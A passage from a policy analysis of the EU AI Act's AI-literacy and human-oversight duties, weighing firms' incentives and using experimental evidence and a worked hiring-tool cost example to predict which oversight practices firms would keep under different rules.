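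Oversight also depends on time and effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. A firm that judges recruiters by how many applications they process therefore discourages them from checking the AI's suggestions carefully.

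Seeing an AI fail may make people more careful for a short while. When participants in that experiment had just seen the agent fail visibly, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When the agent had completed a task correctly in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they support a recommendation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that overseers train on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. They also suggest that this training would have to happen more often than once a year.

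*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for judging at least 80% of items correctly did not raise overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance. Earlier research had found that higher pay reduced over-reliance on AI, so the evidence on incentives is mixed.

Giving overseers more information can make them worse at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time.

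| Participants' response | Overall advice only | Detailed advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded appropriately, all cases | 61.8% | 66.9% |

In 100 decisions, the richer display led people to follow about seven more correct recommendations (75 × 9.6%) and let through about two more errors (25 × 8.4%). A firm that counts every decision equally would prefer the richer display. But if missing an error is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct recommendation, the plain display is better. The firm may not make that calculation, because a missed error often harms an applicant or a patient rather than the firm.

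There is less evidence on authority, and it comes from interviews. Professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A course cannot give overseers permission to override the system or protect their careers when they do, both of which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends.

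Oversight is also harder when an AI agent carries out a whole task instead of making a recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's finished output does not reliably catch its errors, so people have to supervise it while it works. This takes more time per task, which reduces the savings that led the firm to use an agent.

### Who gains from literacy and who gains from oversight

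A firm keeps a practice if it costs no more than the combined value of the firm's own benefit, outsiders' approval, and the liability and expected sanction it avoids. These amounts differ so much between basic AI literacy and overseer competence that changing the duties from binding to encouraged would probably affect the two very differently. The table gives likely answers, inferred from the law and the experiments, not from surveys.

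| Question | Basic AI literacy | Overseer competence |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Mostly the firm, through faster work and fewer mistakes | Mostly applicants, borrowers or patients |
| Who can see whether the firm provides it? | Its staff, and customers who ask for training records | Almost nobody, unless someone tests the overseers |
| Who might demand it? | Staff and business customers | Works councils, insurers and large customers |
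| What liability remains? | Harm from careless use of AI | Claims by people whom the system treated wrongly |
| What is the expected sanction? | Small, and dependent on national law | None before December 2027 |

Most firms that buy a chatbot will probably train their staff to use it even without a law, since they want value for their money. A firm also benefits somewhat from competent overseers, because it misses out on good employees when a hiring tool rejects good applicants, but it will rarely notice. The rejected applicants lose more, especially if other employers use the same tool and it rejects them everywhere.

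A works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, is the most likely source of outside pressure. It will have a right to know about high-risk systems that affect workers, and it could ask who oversees them. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces a clause that lets national laws and collective agreements protect workers better than the AI Act does, so a union could negotiate for trained overseers without waiting for the EU. It has less reason to negotiate for job applicants, who are not yet its members.

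Customers and insurers could also demand competent overseers. A large company might require its recruitment agency to have them, and an insurer that covers discrimination claims might ask how a client checks its hiring tool. Both would need a way to tell competent overseers from people who have only attended a course, and without one they will probably accept a course certificate as proof of competence.

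Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out a separate duty for some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, describe how people will oversee it and send the results to an authority. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services and some financial uses, such as credit scoring. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt, so no authority will routinely receive a description of its oversight.

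### The liability that remains

A firm may be held responsible for what untrained staff do even if it is not fined. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur warns about breaches of a duty of care, which can occur whether or not Article 4 requires a particular level of AI literacy, so weakening that article does not remove the risk.

This liability influences a firm more when a claim is more likely. A customer who receives false information from a bank employee using a chatbot may well complain to the bank. But a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know how the employer decided, and even one who suspects the hiring tool would have to show that better oversight would have changed the outcome.

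Article 26 will make such claims somewhat easier because employers will have to tell applicants about the tool and keep its logs. Postponing the article therefore weakened two of the firm's reasons to act: the expected sanction and the liability it can avoid.

The training records that the German regulator recommends prove that staff attended training, but not that they are competent. If courts accept these records as proof of care, as American judges have accepted equal-opportunity policies, firms will have a reason to keep better records but little reason to improve human oversight.

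EU privacy law gives firms a similar partial incentive to keep a person in the process, because it protects people from certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But a firm can report a review as long as a person is present, and the experiments suggest that many reviewers would mostly agree with the AI.

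### A 200-person firm with a hiring tool

A hypothetical firm with 200 employees receives 1,000 job applications a year. Its hiring tool rejects 800, and four recruiters read the other 200. The figures and predictions in this example are invented to show how the incentives work.

If reading an application takes five minutes and a recruiter's time costs 45 euros an hour, the tool saves the firm about 3,000 euros a year. Rereading all the rejected applications would use up the entire saving. Good oversight could instead consist of three practices:

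| Practice | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| A day's training on how this tool fails, for four recruiters | 2,000 euros |
| A test on applications where the right answer is known | 700 euros |
| Rereading one in ten rejected applications | 300 euros |
| Total | 3,000 euros |

Oversight would cost as much as the tool saves, though training would be cheaper after the first year if the recruiters stayed. Suppose that better hires bring the firm 500 euros a year, and that oversight lowers the yearly chance of a successful 20,000-euro discrimination claim from 2% to 1%, saving an average of 200 euros a year. Providing all three would then cost the firm 2,300 euros a year more than these benefits are worth. A 50,000-euro penalty would close that gap only if the firm's yearly chance of incurring it were at least 4.6%, or about once in 22 years. If the authority inspected small firms too rarely for that,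 it would have to rely on them to comply out of a sense of duty.

The table below shows how the firm would probably respond to three kinds of rule. The first column assumes that inspectors visit often enough and test the recruiters themselves.

| Practice | Binding duty to ensure competence | Binding duty of effort | Encouragement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI course for office staff | Keep | Keep | Keep, with more on productivity |
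| Policy that names an overseer | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Training on how the hiring tool fails | Keep | Thin out to the vendor's online module | Drop once the first recruiters leave |
| Test on known cases | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Rereading rejected applications | Keep | Thin out to a few when time allows | Drop |

Under a duty of effort, the firm would keep whatever it could show an inspector at little cost. An hour-long online module for four recruiters costs 180 euros in staff time and produces four certificates. If the practice were only encouraged, the firm would keep the policy because it costs almost nothing and a customer might ask for it. In both cases the firm would say that a person reviews every decision, and it might believe this was enough.

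The prediction could be wrong for a particular firm. A firm that had already lost a discrimination case, or whose works council had negotiated checks on the tool, might keep all five practices under any rule. A manager who cares about fair hiring might reread rejected applications because it takes less than seven hours a year. The order in which a firm would drop the practices is more certain than the number it would drop. It would probably drop the test on known cases first, because the test costs money and can only reveal problems.

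### The case for flexibility

Strict training rules could easily fail in a different way. If the law had required 20 hours of AI literacy, every doctor in the Pakistani trial would have complied, and those who saw flawed advice would still have made many more mistakes. Compliance with a rule about hours or course content is easy to check, but the rule encourages firms to spend money on lessons that nobody has shown to work. Firms might achieve more with the same money by paying recruiters to reread rejected applications.

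Fixed rules can also burden small firms, where the person who oversees a hiring tool may be the same person who bought it, uses it and does the payroll. Following a rule designed for a bank's compliance department would take time from that person's other work without necessarily making hiring fairer.

Support can lower the cost of good practice. Small and medium-sized firms can already get help with digital skills from European Digital Innovation Hubs, and several organisations offer free online courses. Practice cases would be especially suitable for sharing, because a vendor could prepare them once for all its customers.

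Suppose that, in the worked example, 900 of the 3,000 euros pays for an outside trainer and the preparation of test cases, and the vendor supplies both free. The gap would shrink from 2,300 to 1,400 euros, and a 2.8% chance of a penalty would be enough to close it, down from 4.6%. Support would make a modest duty more effective, but without a duty the firm would still not have enough reason to act. Most of the remaining cost is recruiters' time, which free material cannot replace.

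A binding duty can also let firms choose their methods if it sets a strict standard for how well overseers perform. A firm could then use courses, practice or experienced hires, provided that its overseers caught enough errors in a test. Authorities could move towards this approach under Article 26, which already requires competent overseers and lets firms decide how to organise oversight, but they would first need a fair test.

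### Measuring competence before 2027

The AI literacy scheme that Interface proposes has three cumulative tiers, L0, L1 and L2. Recruitment screening and credit scoring belong in the top tier because they involve high-risk systems. In the example firm, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Who in the firm | What they learn | Evidence the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All 200 employees | What AI is, which systems the firm uses, common risks and whom to tell about a problem | Record of awareness training |
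| L1 | Office staff who need AI for their work | How their system fails, how to check its output and when to pass on a problem | Training records, with written reasons for the choice |
| L2 | The four recruiters | How to monitor the hiring tool, detect bias and changes in its behaviour, and decide when to override it | A competence assessment, repeated yearly or when the system changes |

The scheme would let the firm focus most of its effort on four people instead of giving all 200 the same course. Interface also distinguishes recording that someone completed a course from checking what they understood, and it advises firms to use the results to improve the training.

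*AI literacy requirements according to Art. 4 AI Act* (2025), a Fraunhofer white paper written under the old Article 4, offers small and medium-sized firms a two-stage method. The firm first analyses what individual employees can do, then compares this with what the organisation needs from each role. This could help a firm identify which recruiters need training, but the firm still has to decide how to judge recruiters' abilities.

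The most direct way to measure how well recruiters catch an AI's errors is to test them on cases with known answers. The test should also include cases where the AI is right, or a recruiter could pass by overriding everything. It needs enough cases to limit the effect of chance, since a recruiter who really catches half of all errors could easily find anywhere from two to eight out of ten. If four such recruiters each faced ten planted errors, the firm could estimate their combined catch rate to within about 15 percentage points. That would be precise enough to identify a serious problem but not to rank the recruiters.

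Test results would also show whether firms have oversight readiness, meaning that trained people with the authority, time and tools to oversee a system are in place before it goes into use. The available figures cover firms' expectations and opinions instead. Bitkom found that 93% of German firms that considered themselves affected by the AI Act expected fairly or very high effort to comply with it, and 56% of all the firms surveyed thought that the law did German companies more harm than good. Firms that expect a lot of work may not have started it. To measure readiness before December 2027, a survey would have to ask firms with high-risk systems who oversees each one, how many hours that person has for the task, and when they last overruled the system.
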